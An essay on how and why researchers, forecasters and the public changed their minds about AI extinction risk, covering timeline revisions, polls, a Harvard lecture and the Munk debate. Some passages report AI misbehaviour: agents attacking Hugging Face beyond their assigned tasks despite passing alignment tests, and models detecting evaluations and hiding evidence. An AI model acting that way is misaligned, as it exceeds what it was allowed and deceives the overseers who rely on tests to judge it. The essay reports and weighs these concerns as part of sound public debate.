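In the autumn of 2026, several well-informed people revised their forecasts within a few weeks. Dwarkesh Patel had once given a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

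One of Patel's two main reasons is evidence from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The other is mathematics. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why language models, which know so much, had never made a discovery by connecting ideas from different fields. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants that it still shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new branches of mathematics, but he thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does. A proof that teaches mathematicians nothing is of limited use to them, but an AI company can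 use any change that makes its models better, even if nobody knows why it works.

All of this is about what AI will be able to do, and Patel's new forecast is not an estimate of the risk. When he introduced the debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Patel called timelines "a big crux" in their disagreement about whether AI would soon kill everyone. But he also mentioned the question of how AI will treat people, so he does not seem to think the risk depends only on timelines.

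Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field, changed his mind about whether language models are dangerous. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he says he always believed that some computer processes could lead humanity to "a bad or nonexistent future", but he didn't expect language models to be among them. He had expected them to follow the same pattern as earlier kinds of AI, which looked mysterious until researchers understood their limits and then seemed like ordinary software.

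Selsam is now extremely concerned. His main reason is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker and weaker evidence of what they would do if nobody could stop them. He expects models to seem aligned when they are not. He thinks slower development would not fix this and that the public debate has overlooked it.

Patel and Selsam both still accept the main technical objection to today's AI, which is that it learns poorly. Selsam thinks language models need far more data than people to become competent, and that they learn only superficially once in use. Patel spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning makes them less useful at work, and still says they are worse than people at almost everything. But both stopped believing that this weakness would hold AI back for long or keep it safe. A campaigner would not have needed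 to convince them that language models learn well.

Paul Christiano was worried about AI long before 2026, but in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he says he has come to see a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He attributes this risk to the recent growth in AI's abilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. He told Patel in November that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

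The same month, Christiano told an audience that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. If such a disaster requires superintelligence of the kind he described to Patel, the two figures imply that this superintelligence would lead to disaster about 60% of the time. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. The two events differ slightly, but he now gives a similar probability for a single year. Wilkins objects that Christiano's position on OpenAI's board undermines what he says. Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acted well.

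Liam Robins's p(doom) rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year, mostly because he became more willing to trust a long argument (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). He had already expected rapid progress, and new evidence had only a modest effect. He used to work out the risk from his own reasoning and then cut the answer heavily before publishing it. He now thinks that this correction was "completely wrong" and had shrunk his estimate more than tenfold. His reasoning on its own gives 42.22%, which he still reduces, but by much less.

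### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo has published enough forecasts to check whether his fear of AI changes when his timelines do. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median years he has forecast for AGI since 2018.

| Date of forecast | Median year | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Worked out later from a 30% chance by 2040 |
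| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Worked out later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | His forecast was for "the point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Colleagues' argument about how far test scores fall short of real work |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in his team's scenario, *AI 2027* |

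In January 2026 he moved the date again, to December 2030. Newspapers treated the change as a retreat, and the *Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the team's earlier most likely year with its later 50% date, which made the change look bigger than it was. The most likely single year for an event can be 2027 even if there is only a 50% chance of it happening by 2030, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

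The forecasts then moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

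Six weeks later the whole team expected this in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

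Kokotajlo does not seem to have become less worried about the danger when he moved his forecasts later. The post listing those forecasts does not include matching risk estimates, but in January 2026 the team still held that superintelligence might come soon and that people should prepare for it. Clarke reports in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that Kokotajlo saw the extra years as a chance to act, because the problem of making AI serve human interests remained unsolved.

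The reasons Kokotajlo gave the Senate also concern control. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo said the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway, although they had done reasonably well on alignment tests. He said such behaviour will become harder to notice because AI systems increasingly know when someone is evaluating them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. These problems would remain if AGI arrived in 2035, although researchers would have longer to work on them.

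The date matters more to his advice. When automated research seemed a year away, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown and said companies were not on track to align such systems in time. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect everyone to be dead by then, and that his forecast that people would lose control assumed no substantial slowdown, so it would not apply if politicians brought one about.

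The forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* makes the same link between time and policy. It accepts that humanity may get only one attempt at AGI. The writer would be fairly relaxed if we had 1,000 years to get it right, but would want to stop building AI now if we had ten. Kokotajlo's change of forecast from 2027 to 2030 makes little difference on that scale.

### Becoming less worried

Alexander Turner, who reviewed the 2019 debate between LeCun and Russell under the name TurnTrout, helped make the argument for instrumental convergence respectable. He led the work on theorems showing that, in many settings, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open and gaining power. In 2024 he argued that many of the usual arguments for extinction by AI were wrong, and he has said he regrets how people used his theorems. The theorems describe an agent that always makes the best choice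 for its goal, and he came to think that training does not produce agents like that.

Turner did not conclude that AI was safe, and he still worried about people building agents out of AI models and giving them large projects. He and Yudkowsky changed their minds in opposite directions about whether dangerous goals appear by default, and neither change depends on when superintelligence arrives.

Bengio has also become more hopeful. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had grown by a large margin over the previous year because of research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. LawZero is working on an AI that would try to understand the world and predict the effects of actions without having goals of its own. Such a system could check what other AI agents propose to do and block anything too dangerous.

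Bengio's new hope, too, depends on goals and control, but these are only half of the problem he described to sceptics. Even if researchers learned to control a superintelligence, he wrote, people would still need institutions to stop a company or government from abusing it. A technical solution also helps only if every developer uses it.

### What academics responded to

Famous researchers may differ from the people campaigners usually meet. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had 100 to 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, most of them PhD students. These ranged from short chats at a poster to talks and long discussions. He described them in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), published in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

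Most people were more open than he had expected, and they usually let him explain even if the idea sounded like science fiction at first. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive. PhD students could follow the technical arguments but had already committed to other topics. Postdocs and professors dismissed the problem most often, although he spoke to only a handful of professors. He suggests this was because they had more status to lose by changing fields, knew much more than he did, and had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing.

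Many academics assumed AI was a tool that would do what people wanted, and worried more about governments using it for surveillance. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended behaviour was less far-fetched than it had seemed. Some had thought "AI safety" meant fairness or self-driving cars.

Hobbhahn did worst when he opened with human extinction. People suspected him of using enormous stakes to make up for a weak argument, or of wanting attention. He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as how to control a system or work out what is happening inside it. Many conversations still reached extinction, but only after about 30 minutes. Admitting that experts were very unsure also worked better than announcing that everyone would die. He found that academics took papers much more seriously than blog posts, and he recommends explaining the problem without pressing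 people to agree.

A reader asked Hobbhahn which senior academics had taken him seriously. He answered that taking him seriously was strongly correlated with believing that AI would transform the world soon, though he warned that his sample was too small for general conclusions. His answer supports the view that timelines matter, but when another reader suggested telling academics that they had no time for 20-year career plans, he replied that most people think you're crazy if you talk about short timelines.

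These two observations are consistent if people base their timelines on what they see AI do, and hardly at all on what campaigners tell them. Hobbhahn thought the conversations had become easier over the years because AI had improved enough for people to imagine the problems, but he admitted that his pitch might have improved, or that people might have trusted him more as he became more senior.

Academics who accepted that AI risk was important mostly kept their research topics, and many wanted to describe their existing work as AI safety. That was a reasonable choice for someone who needed publications. Hobbhahn had more success when he suggested work close to what a person already did. For example, someone who worked on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it, could study how to specify the rewards.

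In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn said he was now talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who were much more receptive. He found it "quite intuitively scary" to hear that companies were building something smarter than people without knowing how to control it. More people than he had expected went on to spread the message or change what they did, but he estimated that probably fewer than one in ten changed their actions.

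### How far to trust these accounts

People often don't know why they changed their minds. Eli Lifland, a professional forecaster who works with Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AGI from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. Two years later, in the AI Futures Project's list, he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, and guessed that GPT-4 was part of the reason. By mid-2024 he had moved to 2035, and he had forgotten the reason for that too, except that he had been spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. Few people who changed their minds are this frank, and those who have explained the change in many interviews probably remember their explanation better than the events.

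The reason someone gives for changing their mind may also be only the last of several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of those who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. If he's right, METR's main contribution was its credibility as an outsider. That would match the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people expect to learn most from seeing people they trust change their minds.

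Publicity biases the sample further, because researchers who read the same news as those who resign, but stay in their jobs, don't make headlines. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned over safety, and his post set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. By October he was one of the former insiders testifying to New York City Council, as Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted little attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to earlier events that year, which had already made the audience nervous.

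Surveys of ordinary researchers help correct for this. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 70% in 2023. Concern was therefore widespread outside the companies, but it was rising much more slowly than the famous conversions might suggest. The survey was too early to show any effect of the events of 2026.

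Unlike Hinton and Bengio, LeCun still expects advanced AI to remain a tool, although he saw ChatGPT appear at the same time and has heard Bengio's arguments repeatedly. ChatGPT's release alone therefore can't explain why the other two changed their minds. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so ChatGPT did not bring the date forward for him as it did for Bengio. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timelines, because he also disagrees with Bengio about goals.

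The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is a better comparison for the converts of 2026, because he accepts more of the facts that impressed them. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he agrees that the leading companies have thousands of AI agents doing fairly productive work. He knows about the attack on Hugging Face, but says that going from such incidents to extinction "feels very religious". He thinks San Francisco's competitive culture amplifies any worry about AI, and remembers that dangers people predicted in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on time. Lambert may be right about the culture, since Lifland's account suggests that colleagues do affect people's forecasts. But colleagues outside San Francisco may also make people too calm.

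In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams points out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines predictions about the direction, speed and scale of change. Someone can accept that AI will increasingly automate its own development and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. Evidence that persuades such a person about the direction may not change their view of the danger.

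The table sorts the main cases by the reason each person gave. It can't show how common each reason is, because it includes only people whose changes of mind became public.

| Stated reason | Person | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI arriving sooner | Bengio, 2023 | Began to warn the public |
| | Patel, 2026 | Forecast of AI's abilities, not an estimate of risk |
| AI arriving sooner, and learning better than people | Hinton, 2023 | Began to warn the public |
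| AI arriving sooner, and alignment still unsolved | Christiano, 2026 | Came to see the danger as very near |
| Goals and control | Yudkowsky, early 2000s | Stopped expecting superintelligence to be moral |
| | Selsam, 2026 | Came to see language models as dangerous |
| | Turner, 2024 | Less worried about AI developing dangerous goals by default |
| | Bengio, 2026 | More hopeful about a technical solution |
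| What experts thought | Karnofsky, 2012–2016 | From critic to funder |
| How to weigh a long argument | Robins, 2026 | p(doom) up from 3.38% to 17.42% |

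## Arguments tested in polls, a lecture and a staged debate

People who look back on a change of mind may misremember when it happened or why. One way to avoid this problem is to ask people how dangerous they think AI is before and straight after they hear an argument. Researchers and event organisers have done this with online survey participants and with audiences at a Harvard lecture and a public debate in Toronto. The changes in opinion were mostly small and not always in the direction the people making the arguments wanted.

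### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, collected ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and tested them on the public in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5 and gave their estimate again.

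The question presupposed that advanced AI would arrive but set no deadline, and none of the ten arguments was about timing. The polls therefore can't show whether an earlier arrival date would worry people.

People's estimates were already high, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. After reading an argument in the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise for the ten arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

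The table groups the arguments by how well they raised estimates. The descriptions follow AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

| Result | Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about futures that others would find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
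| | Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| | Inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand over most decisions and lose control |
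| Poor | Black boxes | Developers do not understand how their AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that can leave everyone worse off |
| | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks |
| Worst | Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability |

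According to AI Impacts, the three most successful arguments are about normal human processes getting out of hand. Someone who thinks AI will always be a tool can accept all three, because none depends on AI having its own goals. The three arguments ranked in the middle are about AI as a new and threatening kind of agent, an idea many sceptics reject.

The results for a control text are a reason for caution before advising campaigners to talk about terrorists and dictators. AI Impacts gave this text to some people and introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. It was less effective at raising estimates, but still did better than two of the ten real arguments.

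This weakens every other result, because if people respond to an irrelevant text much as they respond to a real argument, some of the 1.3-point rise may have nothing to do with the arguments. People may have forgotten their first answer, guessed what the pollsters wanted to hear or thought about AI for another minute. The ratings are an even worse guide, since a campaigner who chose the arguments that people called compelling could end up choosing the irrelevant text about music. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

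The groups were also too small to rank the arguments reliably. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text and about 16 of those changed their estimate. Each text can be scored by the number of people who raised their estimate minus the number who lowered it. Even if all eleven texts were useless, and each person who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, the best text would typically score about 13 points higher than the worst.

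The same problem affects the overall result. In a group of 500, 20% and 15% are 100 and 75 people, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. But AI Impacts began polling partly to find out whether the arguments it considered weak would also fail with the public, and they roughly did, which is one sign that the ranking is more than noise.

The first, much smaller round gave a clearer result. In that round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, under the argument that AI would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, it noted that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them. After reading the arguments and counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 80 polls.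 When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds were separate polls, not a proper experiment, but the counterarguments are the most likely explanation for the difference.

A few objections could reverse an argument's effect. This reaction seems sensible, because someone who starts at 24% has probably heard warnings about AI before and may be hearing the objections for the first time. One reader found the reversal embarrassing for humanity and suggested following each objection with a reply. The reversal does mean that an argument that works in a leaflet could fail as soon as a sceptic answers it.

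People's estimates also depended on the answer format. They gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. The research group Rethink Priorities found a larger difference between formats. When it offered Americans a choice of phrases, about 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it later asked for a percentage, the median answer was 15%, according to Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The most common answer was about 1%. Many people probably have no settled number in mind, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence of what they believe.

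AI experts also barely changed their views when Field gave them short texts to read. A longer event where a speaker can answer objections might be more persuasive.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for extinction in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, and so may be better than other kinds of AI at understanding what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

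About 180 people came to the public event, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The question told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which probably made the estimates higher.

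| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers' estimates changed most. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried; eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates before the talk, so the experts' results can't be explained simply by high starting estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. A more ordinary explanation is that the experts had heard Soares's case before. Two decreases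 are too few to need explaining.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

The survey also offered ranges instead of exact percentages, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. A move from 59% to 61% would have crossed into the next range and counted as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% would have counted as no change.

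The bigger problem for learning how to persuade sceptics is that hardly any attended, so the event mostly made worried people more worried. The audience had chosen to hear about a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About six of the 89 people didn't agree beforehand, and about four didn't afterwards.

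The speaker, Soares, was also a co-author of the study. This is no reason to doubt the figures, but some people may have given the answers they thought he wanted, and there was no comparison group to show how many. People also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. Those whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a rousing speech would have the same effect, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

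### The Munk Debate

Kestin raised objections with Soares but wasn't trying to win a debate. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put two teams on stage and let the audience vote before and after. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for the motion against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell.

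Before the debate, all four explained their positions in interviews with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, which The Hub published. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. It might relentlessly pursue a goal that didn't match ours, as people have driven species to extinction by clearing forests for money. Someone might use it to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that didn't, until people were no longer in control or needed.

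Bengio mainly argued that once AI smarter than people was widely available, somebody would almost certainly give it malicious or badly thought-out instructions. He also argued from instrumental convergence. He didn't know when such AI would arrive, but said he would be worried even if it was 20 years away, given how little people had done about climate change in decades.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it to asking for safe jet engines in 1930. He said people would start with systems much less intelligent than themselves and improve them step by step. If they couldn't make the technology safe, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He repeated his point that machines would lack the drives evolution gave people, and added that even orangutans have no wish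 to dominate.

Mitchell argued that AI systems are tools with no desires, and that society has many layers of institutions to protect it from a sudden shock. She thought misuse by bad actors was the only existential threat that was at all plausible, and didn't believe AI would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. She also complained that journalists exaggerate what AI does by itself. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to get past a test meant to keep out bots. According to Mitchell, a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and the model couldn't access the web.

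LeCun and Mitchell both argued against the motion but disagreed about timelines. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarises LeCun as accepting that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were missing, and Mitchell as denying this. LeCun told The Hub that a shorter timeline had alarmed Hinton, but that others who had long thought about the subject did not agree that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate. A listener persuaded that superintelligence was near would have had to reject one of Mitchell's main reasons for voting against the motion, but could still have voted against it for LeCun's reasons.

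Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a three-point swing shows only the net change. The totals would have been the same if 10% of the audience had switched to supporting the motion and 13% to opposing it.

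The warning side may not have lost any ground. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. If nobody had changed their mind, but 44% of the motion's supporters and 50% of its opponents had replied, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. On the other hand, von Wendt watched the show of hands in the hall and thought the part of the audience visible behind the stage was almost evenly divided, so the real swing may have been larger.

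Von Wendt, who supported the motion and admits to being "heavily biased", suggests several reasons for a loss. Bengio and Tegmark needed people to follow unfamiliar reasoning, while Mitchell could rely on ideas everyone knows, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology. Bengio and Tegmark also agreed about nearly everything, whereas Mitchell dismissed the risk entirely and LeCun took it half seriously, which made LeCun look like the moderate. Von Wendt thinks pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, might have worked better.

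This is guesswork, and there is a simpler explanation. By June 2023 the audience had heard months of alarming news about AI. 67% of them arrived agreeing with the motion, and many had probably never heard a leading AI researcher argue against it at length. The debate exposed them to the other side, as the lists of counterarguments did in AI Impacts' first round. The side supporting the motion also had more supporters to lose than to gain.

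The wording may have helped LeCun too. He claimed that engineers would make AI safe, not that it would be safe however people built it. A listener who agreed could vote for the motion because AI was a threat that people would overcome, or against it because there was no threat. Bengio could have accepted most of what LeCun said about the need for hard engineering work and still disagreed about how likely it was to succeed.

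Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction is a distraction, and a reader of von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed chances to answer this. They could now answer it with evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms.

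Another reader agreed with LeCun and Mitchell before the debate but moved closer to Bengio after it. This reader heard nothing new from the sceptics and thought Bengio made a few good points, including that language models had exceeded most expectations and so left less time to adapt. Tegmark put the reader off, partly by appealing to authority.

### Quoting the experts

Three weeks before the debate, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known appeal to authority on the subject, the one-sentence statement that Hinton signed. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the statement under the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and listed the signatories' credentials. The signatories included three Turing Award winners, the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

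The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts share that concern. This could matter a good deal to people who are reassured by experts' silence, as Karnofsky once was.

Jamie E and Moss polled 2,407 US adults a few days after the sentence was published and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. But they estimated that 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. Kestin and Soares cite two other polls with the same wording, in which 70% of US voters agreed in July 2023 but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. These polls don't show that the famous names persuaded anyone, because the pollsters didn't compare people's opinions before and after they learned who had signed.

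Some of the people who disagreed explained why in a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.)

| Reason for disagreeing | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
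| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

About a fifth therefore gave a reason about timing. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Many others objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons may provoke a backlash. Some of these people might have supported action on AI if the sentence had not ranked it beside two dangers they considered much worse.

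Quoting experts did worst in AI Impacts' polls, although AI Impacts notes that campaigners do it constantly. A reader who commented on the results blamed the 5% figure that the text gave as an example of the "substantial credence" experts put on extinction. The average participant already said 24%, and so would have learned from the text that experts were less worried.

If people moved a third of the way from their own estimate to the experts' 5%, someone at 24% would drop to about 18%, while a sceptic at 0.1% would rise to about 1.7%. Reading the same figure could therefore reassure most of the public and alarm a sceptic. However, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were not moved that easily, even though they knew the other side's much higher figures.

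The reader also suspected that people first give a higher number than they believe, because the world would look very different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, the experts' figure may only have shown them what a sensible answer looks like, without changing how worried they were.

The Center for AI Safety's statement avoids this problem because it contains no number, so AI Impacts' result is not strong evidence against it. To compare the two approaches, pollsters could show one group the names of worried experts, another group the 5% figure and a third group both. They would also need a control text and far more than 45 people in each group.

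Who delivers the message may also matter. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* had seven groups of 50 Americans each read or watch a different news item about the danger. The groups' mean estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rose by about 4 to 11 points. Items from more trusted outlets, such as *The Economist* and CNN, tended to make people more concerned than those from Fox News. But the largest rise and one of the smallest both came from articles in *Time*, one by Yudkowsky and the other by Barten and Yampolskiy, so trust in the outlet can't fully explain the differences. The Observatory also reported no control group, and AI Impacts' text about music shows how important one is.

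Credentials can also make a warning less persuasive. Mitchell told The Hub that it is "great marketing" to say your AI could destroy humanity, and a sceptic who shares that suspicion will not be reassured that the heads of three AI companies signed. No leader of Meta had signed when the center issued its press release, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. The Toronto audience then heard him and Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, contradict each other, so anyone who wanted to know which of them was right had to judge their arguments.

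## Warning of extinction or of nearer harms

An argument can raise someone's p(doom) without getting them to act. Campaigners who want new laws therefore have to decide whether to open by saying plainly that AI could kill everyone, or to start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and bring up extinction later or not at all.

### Eighteen messages

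Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend beginning with the nearer harms. They wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

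This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas someone who rates them one at a time can give them all top marks. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking doesn't neatly separate near harms from distant ones. Inequality and mental health are problems today, yet both scored poorly, and weapons of mass destruction scored higher than either. The mental health average was neutral without one message, in which an imaginary user said their AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so a single clumsy sentence can lower a theme's score a lot, and that may have happened to existential risk too.

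A contest like this only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that extinction warnings fail to persuade people or that the top message succeeds. Nobody in the test signed an actual petition. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences and themes that will get the public to act on AI, and so benefits from evidence that the choice of theme matters. But they also believe the danger of extinction is real and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had little reason to want those warnings to come last.

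The foundation had already surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues use these figures to support their choice of themes, but also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Warnings about jobs therefore can't have done better than warnings about extinction simply because more people worry about jobs.

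### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. First, people avoid thinking about death, and according to terror management theory, being reminded of it makes them cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever reminded them. Second, people underestimate exponential growth (something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year), so a scenario in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress feels unrealistic. Third, people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

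The message test compared themes, and a theme can lose for many reasons, so the test didn't examine any of these explanations. The evidence for them comes from experiments on other topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to AI is an inference. A proper test of the first explanation might give two groups the same warning about losing control of AI but mention death to only one of them.

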